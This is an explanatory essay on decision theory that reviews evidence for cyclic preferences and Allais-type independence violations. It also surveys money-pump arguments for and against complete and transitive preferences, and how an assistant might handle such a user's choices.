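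If a person has a utility function u, we can define the strength of their preference for x over y as v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). These strengths add up, so v(x, z) = v(x, y) + v(y, z), and a person who prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z. Preferences can form a cycle only when their strengths don't add up this way.

The model that Ranyard and colleagues fitted to Tversky's data is a function of this kind. It assumes that a person weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, and that the balance shifts steadily as the lotteries get further apart. For the first student, the strength of preference for the lottery with the larger prize is 2.52 − 0.98n, where n is the number of steps between the two lotteries in the table. This gives v(a, b) = 1.54 and v(b, d) = 0.56. With a utility function, v(a, d) would have to be their sum, 2.10, but the formula gives −0.42,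 so she prefers d. Converted into choice probabilities, these strengths predict that she takes the larger prize 82% of the time when the lotteries are neighbours and 20% of the time when they are a and e, which is close to what she did.

Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, also yields a function of this kind. Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and three tickets pay as follows.

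| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| B | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| C | £30 | £10 | £20 |

All three tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. But suppose a man minds large regrets disproportionately, so that missing out on £20 is four times as bad as missing out on £10. With A instead of B, he would be £10 worse off on red and on white but £20 better off on blue. The £20 gain outweighs the two £10 losses for him, so he prefers A to B. For the same reason, he prefers B to C and C to A. Someone who picks whichever ticket is more likely to pay more would have the opposite cycle, since B pays more than A on two of the three colours.

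A function v gives every pair of options a positive number, a negative number or zero, so preferences must still be complete, though they need not be transitive.

Ranyard and colleagues fitted their gradual model and a second model, in which preferences switch abruptly at a threshold, to Tversky's data and to four repetitions of his experiment. Three of the repetitions used participants who hadn't been selected for seeming likely to have cycles. Among these 77 participants, the best-fitting model violated weak stochastic transitivity for 24 according to standard tests of fit, and for 31 according to Bayesian tests. For 19 of those 31, or about a quarter of all 77, it also violated the triangle inequality. The gradual model usually fitted better than the threshold model, so most of these people seem to have given some weight to small differences in probability, whereas Tversky suggested that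 people ignored them.

These numbers depend on which models are compared. The comparison left out models in which a person has a fixed ranking and a separate error rate for each pair, like the man in Birnbaum's example. When Brown and colleagues included such models for one of the repetitions, a cyclic model was best for only 7 of the 30 participants, compared with 11 or 16 in Ranyard and colleagues' analyses.

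Cycles that recur in the same people are harder to explain as noise. Ranyard and colleagues used one set of choices to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity in another. The Bayesian analysis supported a cyclic model for 20 of the 29 people predicted to violate it, but for only 5 of the 31 others. Random slips would not recur in the same people like this, although a person with a stable mixture of rankings or stable error rates could also repeat the pattern.

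### Using response times to find real cycles

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues test whether cycles come from mistakes by measuring how long people take to choose. Psychologists have known for over a century that people answer easy questions faster and more accurately than hard ones. The weaker someone's preference for x over y, the longer they should take to choose and the more often they should choose y by mistake. If cycles come from mistakes, they should therefore contain slow choices.

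Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this on two existing datasets. Davis-Stober and colleagues had asked 60 people to choose between the lotteries in each of 20 pairs, 12 times in each of four conditions. Kalenscher and colleagues had asked 30 people to choose between the lotteries in each of 10 pairs, 20 times each, while in a brain scanner. The second experiment is also one of the repetitions that Ranyard and colleagues analysed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a decision fast if the person's average response time for it was below her median response time.

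In the first set of data, people violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 21% of the possible cycles, and 54% of these violations involved only fast choices. In the second set, the figures were 15% and 90%. If half of a person's choices were fast and speed was unrelated to cycles, only about one in eight three-step cycles would contain only fast choices.

They also developed a stricter method. For any time limit t, count how often the person chooses x within t and how often she chooses y within t. If x is ahead or level at every time limit, and strictly ahead at some, she prefers x. In symbols, the condition is

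p(x, y) F(x, y)(t) ≥ p(y, x) F(y, x)(t) for every t,

where F(x, y)(t) is the share of her choices of x over y that she makes within t.

The argument for this condition assumes that each choice depends on v(x, y) plus some noise that averages zero. The sign of the total determines what she chooses, and its size determines how quickly she chooses it. She chooses within a short limit only when the total is large in either direction. If x leads at every limit, then totals above any given size in favour of x are at least as common as totals of that size in favour of y, so the average total must favour x. Since the noise averages zero, the average total is v(x, y), so she prefers x. The noise doesn't need to be symmetric or the same for every pair, so the method also covers mixtures of rankings and pairs with different error rates.

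Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a cycle a revealed transitivity violation if every pair in it meets the response-time condition. In the brain-scanner experiment, subject 26 chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 in 55% of trials, the $475 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 80%, and the $450 gamble over the $500 gamble in 60%. These majority choices form a cycle, but the last pair does not meet the condition, so the cycle may be noise. Subject 27 had a similar cycle, with choice frequencies of 65%, 90% and 60%, and all three pairs met the condition.

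| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for which the method identified a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Possible cycles for which it identified every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those that were actual cycles | 19% | 14% |
| Share of weak stochastic transitivity violations confirmed | 19% | 40% |

These figures are all averages across people, who varied widely. In the brain-scanner experiment, the share of actual cycles ranged from 0% to 50%, with a median of 9%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard the confirmed cycles as a lower bound, since some of the undetermined ones may be real too.

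Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed cycles. The claim holds only if stronger preferences produce faster choices. A person who habitually grabs the larger prize before looking at the odds would make fast errors, and the method would wrongly count them as preferences. The researchers reply that inattention usually slows people down. Among the 30 people in the scanner, they also found no significant link between how often someone chose a plainly worse lottery and how many confirmed cycles that person had, but the sample is too small to rule one out.

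Sampling error is a bigger problem. The theorem concerns a person's true choice probabilities and response times, but the procedure treats the measured ones as exact. Subject 27's 60% is 12 choices out of 20, and someone choosing by tossing a fair coin would pick that option at least 12 times in about a quarter of such sets. The response times add some information, but a few of the confirmed cycles could still be due to chance, so the lower bound is less secure than it looks. The study also has no public record of peer review. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first circulated *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* in 2022, and Lancaster University's repository still listed it as an unrefereed working paper in December 2025.

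### Which choices produce cycles, and how often

The most common confirmed cycles occurred when people accepted a series of small trade-offs but rejected the combined trade-off. One cycle in the brain-scanner experiment follows Tversky's pattern. Three times in a row, people gave up three percentage points of probability for another $25. But when they compared the first and last options directly, they gave up the $75 to get the nine points back. The experimenters converted these dollars into euros at 100 to 1, so each step was worth €0.25.

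The shortest of the most common cycles in the other experiment runs the opposite way. People twice accepted a prize $1.27 smaller for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, then accepted a chance 2/24 lower for a prize $2.54 larger. Someone who ignores small differences in money might do this, but someone who ignores small differences in probability would not. The ten most common cycles in that experiment all involved lotteries whose prizes were $1.27 apart, and none involved the other set, whose prizes were at least $3.13 apart.

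According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' review, researchers have also reported cycles outside lotteries, in choices between sums of money paid at different dates and between products with several features, such as sound systems and flight plans. The evidence is weaker for choices between hypothetical medical treatments and between potential sexual partners. Most of these studies didn't use response times, so the doubts about noise apply to them too.

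The percentages of cycles also overstate how many preferences don't fit a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues show that reversing a single pair in a ranking of 102 items can create from one to a hundred three-step cycles, depending on how far apart the two items are. If a woman ranks Tversky's five lotteries in order from a to e, except that she prefers e to a, only one of her ten preferences doesn't fit the ranking, but three of the ten possible groups of three lotteries form a cycle.

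The best estimate from these studies is that between a quarter and two fifths of people have some cyclic preferences in experiments like Tversky's. Those experiments used lotteries chosen to provoke cycles, and the upper end of the range is doubtful because other analyses of the same data gave lower figures. Even in these experiments, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that more than four fifths of the possible cycles they could fully determine were transitive. Cycles are probably rarer when the options don't form a chain of small trade-offs, but none of these studies measured how much rarer.

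## Violations of independence, and whether people correct them

A person whose preferences have no gaps or cycles may still violate independence if mixing two lotteries with the same third one changes which she prefers. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who posed it to Leonard Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952. Savage's answers violated independence, even though his theory of rational choice included a version of it.

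### The Allais paradox

Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. A woman first chooses between options A and B, and then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance and $5 million is much more than $1 million. But on the first eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. On the other 89 tickets, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well.

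To see the conflict in numbers, let the utility of nothing be 0. Preferring A to B requires

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m),

which simplifies to 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m). Preferring D to C requires 0.10u(5m) > 0.11u(1m). No utility function can satisfy both.

### Two corrections, and what they do to other decisions

An assistant that maximises expected utility for this woman has to overrule one of her choices. If we set u(5m) to 1, the assistant can keep A over B only if u(1m) is above 10/11, or about 0.909. The first million would then be worth more than ten times as much to her as the next four million. To keep D over C, the assistant needs u(1m) to be below 10/11.

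The correction also affects decisions unrelated to Allais's tickets. Suppose the woman is suing a company, which offers her $1 million to settle. If she refuses, she has a 10 in 11 chance of winning $5 million at trial and otherwise gets nothing. The expected utility of the trial is 10/11. Each assistant respects one of the two preferences she expressed, but the first sets u(1m) above 10/11 and settles, while the second sets it below and goes to trial.

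The second correction also leaves more of the assistant's choices undecided. The first puts u(1m) between 0.909 and 1, so the assistant would never give up $1 million for a coin toss that pays $5 million on heads and nothing on tails. The second allows any value from 0 to 0.909, so the assistant might accept the coin toss (at 0.3, for example) or refuse it (at 0.8). To choose a value, the designer has to ask the woman about more gambles, and her new answers may violate independence too.

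The assistant could keep both choices if it described the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing may feel worse after choosing B than after choosing D, because with B she gave up a certain million. Suppose u(1m) is 0.9 and this regret lowers the utility of getting nothing under B from 0 to −0.2. B's expected utility is 0.899, just below A's 0.9, while D still beats C by 0.100 to 0.099. The explanation is less believable if u(1m) is 0.5, because the regret would have to lower utility by more than 4.5, which is four and a half times the difference between nothing and $5 million. A designer who can freely add feelings to outcomes can make any set of choices fit, so the assistant would need some evidence that she has this regret.

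### How robust the effects are

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It tends to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. According to *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, 38 of the 81 experiments showed the usual pattern, 27 showed no effect and 16 showed the reverse, in which people choose B and C.

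The common-ratio effect, which Allais also described, is somewhat more reliable. Suppose a man prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four leaves him a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Independence requires him to still prefer the $3,000 gamble, since the change only mixes each option with a 75% chance of nothing. People often switch to the $4,000 gamble. The same review covers 143 versions of this experiment, with 14,909 observations. It finds the usual effect in 85 versions, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15.

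However, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that such experiments reveal little about preferences, because noise in people's choices can produce the same pattern. Suppose the man's utilities are 1 for $4,000 and 0.85 for $3,000. The certain $3,000 then leads the 80% chance of $4,000 by 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. Dividing both probabilities by four cuts this lead to 0.0125. If his judgement of the difference varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.05, he picks the $3,000 option about 84% of the time in the first decision and 60% in the second. A researcher would record a common-ratio effect, although his underlying preferences satisfy independence. If he slightly preferred the $4,000 options, the same noise would produce the reverse effect, as McGranaghan and colleagues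 prove.

McGranaghan and colleagues instead ask participants for valuations. Each participant states the certain sum that would be as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and the prize for which a 25% chance would be as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under independence the two amounts are equal, and under common assumptions about noise, errors should not push their average difference in either direction. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no systematic common-ratio preference.

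This result is in dispute. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuation tests are biased and have little predictive power even if people maximise expected utility. Another experiment used response times to separate preferences from noise, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did for cycles, and found that some people really do have Allais and common-ratio preferences. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) reports violations over a broad range of probabilities in both humans and monkeys, so the violations probably don't arise only because people misread the questions.

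McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, who questioned the common-ratio effect, have since studied it and the common-consequence effect over many combinations of prizes and probabilities. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), they report regular departures from expected utility that none of the leading alternative theories can explain. The direction of a violation therefore seems to depend on the details of the gamble, so an assistant can't assume that everyone overvalues certainty and correct for it with one adjustment. The absence of an average effect also doesn't show that people satisfy independence, because violations in opposite directions can cancel out.

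### Whether people regard their violations as mistakes

Savage changed his mind after he laid out Allais's options by ticket number. He saw that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference to either decision, kept his choice of the certain prize and switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error". This was the first of the two corrections, so it committed him to the more cautious utility function. Sugden and his co-authors (2020) defend Savage's reasoning against a philosophical objection, but deny that it helps behavioural scientists identify errors in other people's choices.

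In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether others would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a hypothetical version of Allais's decisions. Those who had violated independence then read an argument for satisfying it, and those who had satisfied it read Allais's argument for violating it. When everyone chose again, few changed their answers, and violating independence was still the most common pattern.

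Their sample was small and no money was at stake, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite two larger studies that replicate the result. In one of these, 147 people made the choices for real money. The share who violated independence was about 41% both before and after they read the arguments, but many people switched. Of the 60 who first violated independence, 32 accepted the argument against doing so, and of the 87 who first satisfied it, 33 went on to violate it.

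The violations also shifted toward Allais's pattern. At first they were split about evenly between that pattern and its reverse, but afterwards 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse. The study's design partly explains this, since nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern. Still, people seem to have treated the reverse pattern as a mistake and Allais's pattern as a reasonable position.

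Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. For each rule, a subject could have a choice determined by the rule or make it herself. For example, if she accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, she would get A in the choice between A and C. To check that people weren't accepting every rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each one, such as a rule that would give her C instead.

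The subjects then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

Besides independence and transitivity, the experiment covered four other rules:

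- Dominance: choose the lottery that gives the better chance of exceeding any given amount.
- Consistency: make the same choice when the same pair comes up again.
- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose a lottery from three, choose it again when one of the other two is missing.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with another shared part should not change your choice. This is the rule that Allais's pattern breaks, and it follows from independence.

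| Rule | Accepted the rule | Accepted its reverse | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
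| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six | about 85% | 11% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, subjects changed both the rule and the choices, or changed their choices without removing the conflict.

Accepting a rule didn't make subjects more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when subjects resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit the rule about four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices in these cases as mistakes. They suggest that tiredness explains some of the unresolved conflicts, since subjects left more unresolved towards the end of the experiment.

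The evidence that people correct their violations is much weaker for independence than for the six rules together. Subjects left nearly half of the conflicts between independence and their choices unresolved, and changed their choices in only a third. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on independence with 500 people. Those who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, the same rate at which those who had accepted its reverse changed theirs to fit that. Some people may simply have wanted to agree with whichever rule they had accepted.

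Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data rule by rule and gave equal weight to people with few and many conflicts. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only rules for which subjects corrected their choices significantly more often than they did for the reversed rule. In a new experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though the effect was smaller. People corrected about 21% of their violations of this rule and 7% of their violations of its reverse.

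The finding on transitivity suggests that people often welcome having their cycles corrected, which helps designers who want to remove them. But it rests on only 41 conflicts, and Bayle and colleagues note that one lottery was clearly better than the others in two of the three sets that tested transitivity. Violations in those two sets were probably due to inattention, so the result is little evidence about people whose cycles come from a series of small trade-offs, as in Tversky's lotteries.

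Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the result on independence. People may reject the axiom, or they may find it too complicated to notice when they have broken it. The first explanation fits Slovic and Tversky's results, but it is hard to reconcile with how rarely people dropped independence when they saw the conflict (16% of the time in the laboratory and 24% online). If the second is right, better reasoners should be more willing to correct their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online subjects puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Subjects who scored below average changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped independence in 17%. Those who scored above average did the two about equally often, changing their choices in 27% of conflicts and dropping independence in 30%.

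People also answer different questions in the two kinds of experiment. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, which introduces the axioms in abstract terms, with one that confronts people directly with their own choices. Someone can like a rule in general and still dislike what it requires in a particular case. If she keeps both the rule and the choices after seeing that they conflict, an assistant can't tell from her answers which to overrule.

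### Whether it is rational to care about the spread of outcomes

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people who keep their Allais choices may be rational. In her view, a person can reasonably care about a gamble's average utility and also about how its outcomes are spread, especially the worst ones.

Her theory changes one step in the calculation of expected utility. We can calculate a gamble's expected utility by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak replaces each probability p with r(p), where r is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and reflects the person's attitude to risk. For option B, the worst outcome has utility 0, so its value is

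r(0.99) × u(1m) + r(0.10) × [u(5m) − u(1m)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that she might not get. If u(1m) = 0.5 and u(5m) = 1, A is worth 0.5 and B about 0.495, while C is worth about 0.006 and D 0.010. She therefore prefers A to B and D to C, so the theory accommodates both choices without appealing to regret.

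With the same numbers, the trial is worth (10/11)², or about 0.83, and the settlement is worth 0.5, so this woman would go to trial. An assistant that kept the ranking of A over B by raising u(1m) above 0.909 would settle against her wishes. It would have treated her wish to avoid a small risk of losing a certain million as a lack of interest in larger sums.

The main reply to Buchak is Savage's argument that the chooser has no reason to treat the two decisions differently, whichever ticket comes up. If it is one of tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it is one of the first eleven, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Buchak can answer that this argument considers the tickets one at a time, whereas the spread of outcomes is a feature of the whole gamble, and A removes every chance of getting nothing while C does not.

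Defenders of independence can strengthen their case by asking what the woman would prefer if she learned more about the ticket. If she learned that it was one of the first eleven, A would give her $1 million and B a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, so she would want B, just as she would want the trial. If she learned that it was one of the others, she wouldn't mind which option she had. She prefers A now, even though she knows that she will find B at least as good whichever she learns.

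Buchak's defenders can reply that the news changes the spread of outcomes, so the woman's preference can reasonably change too. But she would then have a reason to avoid the news. If she expects to choose B after hearing that the ticket is one of the first eleven, waiting for the news amounts to choosing B from the start, which is worth 0.495 to her instead of 0.5. An assistant that followed Buchak's theory could respect both of the woman's choices, but it would sometimes turn down free information on her behalf.

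## Whether agents with gaps or cycles can be exploited

Turning down free information is a fairly mild problem. Decision theorists also argue that people who violate the axioms face a more serious one, because someone could offer them a series of trades, each of which they would accept, that leaves them with something worse than they had at the start. This is called a money pump, and it is the usual argument for complete and consistent preferences. The argument gives people a good reason to remove cycles but a poor reason to fill gaps.

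### A money pump for cycles

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells an example from 1955. A dean has three contracts for an academic. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth more to her than the extra $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to her than the difference in rank. She starts with A.

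1. The dean offers C in exchange for A and $20. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.
2. He offers B in exchange for C and $20. She prefers B to C, so she accepts.
3. He offers A in exchange for B and $20. She prefers A to B, so she accepts.

She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. The fee can be any amount small enough not to change her mind. Gustafsson assumes only that someone who prefers one option to another would give up at least a little to get it.

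One reply is that she should think ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will make these three offers and then stop. She can see that if she accepts the second offer, she will also accept the third and end up with A and $60 less. If she refuses the second, she keeps C and has paid only $20. She prefers that outcome, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has not been exploited, because she has paid $20 for a contract she prefers to the one she had.

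The dean can respond by asking for the money first. He tells her that for $20 he will let her keep contract A and make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her A for B, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap her A for C. Both swaps are free. She again reasons backwards from the last offer.

1. At the last offer, she would choose between A and C, and she would take C.
2. At the middle offer, she could take B, or refuse and end up with C. She would take B.
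3. At the first offer, she can keep A for $20, or refuse and end up with B. She prefers A to B even with the fee, so she pays.

She could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers, but her own preferences prevented her from doing so. If her preferences among the contracts don't depend on how much money she has, a longer version of the scheme can cost her more than a million dollars.

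Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed this kind of pump to replace an older one that also worked against people who look ahead. The older pump relied on the hard-to-defend assumption that the victim would go on trusting herself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. The newer pump doesn't need this assumption, because the rational choice for someone who looks ahead always ends the negotiation.

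The academic might still refuse to pay at the start. She would never pick "A with $20 less" from a list of everything she could end up with, since plain A is on the list too. She could therefore adopt a rule against any step that might lead to an outcome she would reject from the full list, as long as she has an alternative. Gustafsson answers that the backward reasoning still gives her a decisive case for paying. He also constructs a pump in which the rule doesn't help.

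In this pump, she holds a ticket that will give her A, B or C with equal probability. The dean offers to leave her alone for $20. If she doesn't pay, he will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, to swap her contract for the one she prefers to it. If she would pay $40 for any of these swaps, she knows she will accept. But the swaps turn A into C, B into A and C into B, so she would still have a one in three chance of each, and $40 less. Refusing to pay the $20 therefore also leads to an outcome she would reject from the full list, so the rule doesn't stop her from paying it.

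One might also object that nobody is likely to meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on luck. That reply matters less to a designer, who wants to know what an assistant will actually lose. A cycle might never cause a loss for an assistant that rarely trades, but an assistant that constantly negotiates with strangers would be easier to exploit.

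### Sticking to a plan

The academic could instead decide at the outset to keep contract A and refuse every offer, including the last one, when she would rather have C. Edward McClennen introduced this approach, called resolute choice, in 1990. It protects her money, but Gustafsson objects that it requires her to choose against her own preference. If the contract descriptions already include everything she cares about, she has no reason to stick with A at the last offer.

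Defenders of resolute choice have several answers. She might change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants C. But if she has to change her preferences to avoid exploitation, that supports the case against the original ones. She might bind herself so that she can't accept the later offers, but the original problem didn't include that option, and it could cost more than the dean's fee. Or she might dislike being exploited so much that she would rather have B than pay for something she could have had for free. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost once she can no longer take it. Plenty of people mind being exploited, so his objection is less convincing than the objections to the first two answers.

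A designer can program an assistant to stick to a plan whether or not philosophers think it rational. But an assistant that refuses C at the last offer overrules the academic's preference for C over A, resolving the cycle during the negotiation instead of beforehand.

### A money pump for gaps

The woman who cannot rank law and philosophy faces a different kind of pump, which Chang suggested in 1997. Let A be a job at a law firm, A− the same job with $1,000 less pay, and B a job in philosophy. She prefers A to A−, and she has a gap between B and each of the two law jobs. She starts with A.

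1. Someone offers her B in exchange for A. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept.
2. He then offers her A− in exchange for B. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may accept again.

If she accepts both offers, she has the law job with $1,000 less, although she could have kept A. But she didn't prefer what she got in either trade to what she gave up, whereas the academic did in every trade. The woman's preferences permit this loss but don't require it, and she can avoid it by refusing either offer. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might end up just swapping one job for another.

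Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a rule that removes even the risk. An agent following the rule never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once the woman has given up A, she therefore refuses A− and keeps B.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes her choose against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she looks ahead. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because it is worse than X, so she has to take Z, although she prefers Y to Z. But by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. She would have foreseen that turning down X could only lead to something worse, so she would have taken X instead. The proof doesn't cover the academic with the three contracts, because her strict preferences aren't transitive.

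Thornley mainly disputes a claim that had circulated among AI safety researchers for about fifteen years. The claim is that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue strategies that are worse for it than other available strategies. Thornley checked the theorems people cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes when a utility function exists and doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse whatever happens, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps link the axioms to losses, but they aren't theorems because they depend on assumptions that a critic can reject.

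### Gustafsson's stronger pump for gaps

Gustafsson thinks a more elaborate money pump can force a loss on the woman. Let A−− be the law job with $2,000 less, and B− the philosophy job with $1,000 less. Her gap is wide enough that she has no preference between any law job and any philosophy job. She starts with A and knows she will receive four offers, one after another. Accepting any offer ends the negotiation, and refusing all four leaves her with A.

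1. A− in exchange for A.
2. A−− in exchange for A.
3. B in exchange for A.
4. B− in exchange for A.

The argument relies on a principle of precaution, that an agent shouldn't pass up an option if doing so might leave her with something worse and couldn't leave her with anything better. At the fourth offer, she has no preference between A and B−, so she might take either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. So she accepts B at the third offer. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between A−− and B, and might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to A−. So she accepts A−, giving up $1,000 to keep a job she already had.

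Thornley's rule blocks this pump. A woman who follows it will not accept B− after turning down B, so she can safely refuse the third offer. The same reasoning lets her refuse the other offers. Gustafsson recognises that such a rule would block the argument, but he denies that rationality can require it. By the fourth offer, B is no longer available, and he doesn't see why an option she can't have should affect her choice between A and B−.

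Gustafsson uses the simpler pump to defend precaution. He argues that someone who trades A for B and then B for A− has acted irrationally, and that the second trade wasn't irrational because she didn't prefer B to A−. The first trade must therefore have been irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she does later, so trading A for B would have been irrational even if she had then kept B.

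Gustafsson holds that precaution applies even when the woman is certain that she would make the safe choice later. This implausibly requires her to pay $1,000 to protect herself from a mistake she knows she won't make. Rationality may not require Thornley's rule, but if it permits the rule, she can avoid the loss by following it. She has to choose between A and B− somehow, and considering what she has already turned down is at least as good as tossing a coin. The case is even stronger for a machine, because its designer can build the rule in.

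Van Hees and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about small-improvement tests, which needn't reveal any obstacle to rational choice when they uncover a gap.

### Petersen's formal result

Thornley's rule guards against losses, but an agent that follows it can still miss available gains. Suppose the woman knows that she can exchange A for B and then B for A+, the law job with an extra $1,000. If she refuses the first exchange because she doesn't prefer B to A, she keeps A when she could have had A+.

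*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) handles both problems with a rule for whole plans. The agent considers the plans still open to it, rules out any that is worse than another, and picks any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another at an earlier stage. Under this rule, the woman rules out keeping A because she can plan to get A+, but she may still choose B. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, and never has to choose against its preferences. The result also covers uncertain outcomes, as long as the agent knows how the decision is structured.

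The proof requires only that no chain of weak preferences returns to its start if any of its links is strict. It doesn't require completeness or full transitivity. This condition, called Suzumura consistency, holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking preserves all of the agent's preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that the condition is enough for rationality, which demands neither completeness nor transitivity.

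### Whether agents gain by filling their gaps

An agent might have a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences even if nobody can force a loss on it. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue this in *Why Not Subagents?*. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows.

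| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee has a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the two could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up a veto, with a random draw to keep the deal fair.

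Suppose that John and David can swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy on 100 evenings, and an anchovy pizza for pepperoni on 200 evenings. Without a contract, they refuse every swap and eat 100 mushroom pizzas and 200 anchovy pizzas. Now suppose they agree to a contract in which John gives up his veto and a single coin toss decides, for all the evenings, whether David gives up his. On average, they will eat 200 anchovy pizzas and 100 pepperoni pizzas. They eat as much anchovy as before, but pepperoni replaces all the mushroom, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

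The contract also leaves the committee with preferences that a utility function can represent. If David gives up his veto, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, the committee ranks anchovy and pepperoni both above mushroom, and a utility function can give those two the same value. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has an incentive to fill its gaps whenever it prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either.

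They acknowledge weak points in the argument. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the contract may fail if they disagree about which offers to expect. The argument fits best when a designer or a training process sets the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead itself.

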